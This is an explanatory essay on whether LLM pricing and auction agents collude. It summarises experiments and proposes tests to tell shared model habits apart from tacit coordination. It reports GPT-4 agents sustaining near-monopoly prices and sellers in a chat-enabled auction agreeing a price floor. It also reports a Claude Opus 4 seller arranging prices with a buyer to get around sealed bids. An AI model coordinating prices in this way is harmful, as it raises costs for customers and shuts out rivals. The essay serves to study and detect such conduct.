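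In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. They tested two prompts, running 21 markets of 300 periods with each. Both told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither suggested colluding. The agents saw each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate.

Prices and profits ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. One prompt repeated that profit was the main goal, and profits came close to a monopolist's. The other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, and it led to lower prices than the first.

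To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes over several periods, as they would if they were punishing price cuts. Fish and colleagues report that high prices persist with GPT-5.2 and that results were similar in auctions.

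Tran and Yu question the evidence that the agents punish each other, because in the same set-up an OpenAI open-weight model that cared only about the current period also followed its rival's past prices. GPT-5.2 did pass their test, since it matched a forced 10% price cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have followed only 37% of it. But only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. The two teams disagree about how reliably GPT-5.2 reaches high prices. Run length may explain some of the disagreement, because Tran and Yu's runs lasted at most 150 periods.

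Tran and Yu also trained small models to set prices and paired each with a copy of itself. Some had trained against a rival that copied their last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting them. Pairs of both kinds charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an observer who saw only prices and profits could not have told the two kinds apart. But the copies trained against the imitator ignored a 10% price cut, which made cutting profitable. Those trained against the undercutter matched the cut, and in four of nine training runs this made it unprofitable.

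### An auction with a chat channel

If agents can send messages, an observer has more direct evidence of collusion than their trades. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated eight-round auctions between three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models. The prompts told the agents to maximise profit and gave them an optional chat channel, but did not mention coordination. In one game, a seller suggested that all the sellers ask for 63 in the next round and not undercut each other. Other sellers took turns at winning.

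Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and rated how illegal the conduct was from 0 to 10. Across 13 models from 2025, the share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 was at 36%.

These scores measure how often o3 judged the conduct anti-competitive, not how much it raised prices. Some of the examples are less clear-cut than a price floor. When sellers could not message each other, a Claude Opus 4 seller repeatedly agreed with a buyer to ask for 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that the trade cleared at 52. Agreeing on a price with a customer is normal business, but here it got around the sealed bids and could shut out other sellers.

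The prompts may also have encouraged this conduct, since they described each agent as solely an execution algorithm, with risk checks handled by another system. The essay leaves open whether an explicit ban on coordinating prices would work. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that GPT-5-mini pricing agents respond to instructions to avoid collusion.

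Agents that talk about cooperating may also fail to do it. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send one message per period, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together. But no trader threatened another, and none reacted when another deviated. An investigator should therefore check whether agents do what their messages propose.

### Shared mistakes and shared weights

Suppose five suppliers' agents submit sealed bids, and each chooses independently from ten equally attractive prices. All five bids would match about once in 10,000 auctions, so identical bids would be strong evidence of collusion. But if the agents are copies of one deterministic model with the same input, their bids will always match, even without collusion. Copies whose answers vary will still match more often than independent agents, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

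In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues compare shared foundation models to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. The comparison describes the possible harm to customers better than the agents' behavior, because a shared model can lead to identical high prices even if each agent ignores the others.

Shared weights may also allow real coordination without messages. An agent that knows its rival is a copy of itself might reason that both will choose the same price, and so choose a high one. Fish and colleagues did not tell their agents that the competitor was an AI, so such reasoning is unlikely to explain their results. An experimenter could test for it by telling some agents that they face a copy and others that they face a different model, while keeping the actual rival the same.

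Changing the mix of agents is another possible test. Keppo and colleagues did this with sellers based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning algorithm | 2–8% |
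| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Replacing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm would break up both a shared habit and a tacit understanding, so a fall in price afterward does not show which one had kept it high. The pair with different model sizes is more informative, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, which is more than two copies making the same mistake. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever goes on inside the agents. That harm is reason enough for a regulator to encourage a variety of algorithms, but it does not establish that particular agents colluded.

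Changes to messages and information separate the explanations better:

| Change | If the agents share a mistake | If they rely on messages | If they rely on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace their messages with ones from another session | Little change | Coordination breaks down | Little change |
| Hide rivals' past prices | Little change | Agents cannot check who kept to the deal | Prices become more competitive |
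| Force one agent to cut its price | No unusual response | Rivals may complain or renegotiate | Rivals respond strongly, and the cut loses money |

Giving copies different roles is a milder way to test for shared mistakes. In Begin and colleagues' forecasting markets, assigning roles such as sceptic and domain expert lowered the error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. If identical bids become rarer when copies have different roles, a shared habit probably caused some of the matches.

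Combining tests can partly make up for a high baseline. Suppose a forced price cut leads to punishment in 80% of colluding pairs and 5% of innocent ones. If a pair punishes the cut, the probability that it is colluding rises from 2% to 24%, or from 17% to 76%. This calculation assumes that innocent pairs with the original pattern are no more likely than other innocent pairs to match a price cut. Copies that tend to repeat whatever price appears in their prompt might both show the pattern and match the cut, so an experimenter should measure how often innocent pairs do both.
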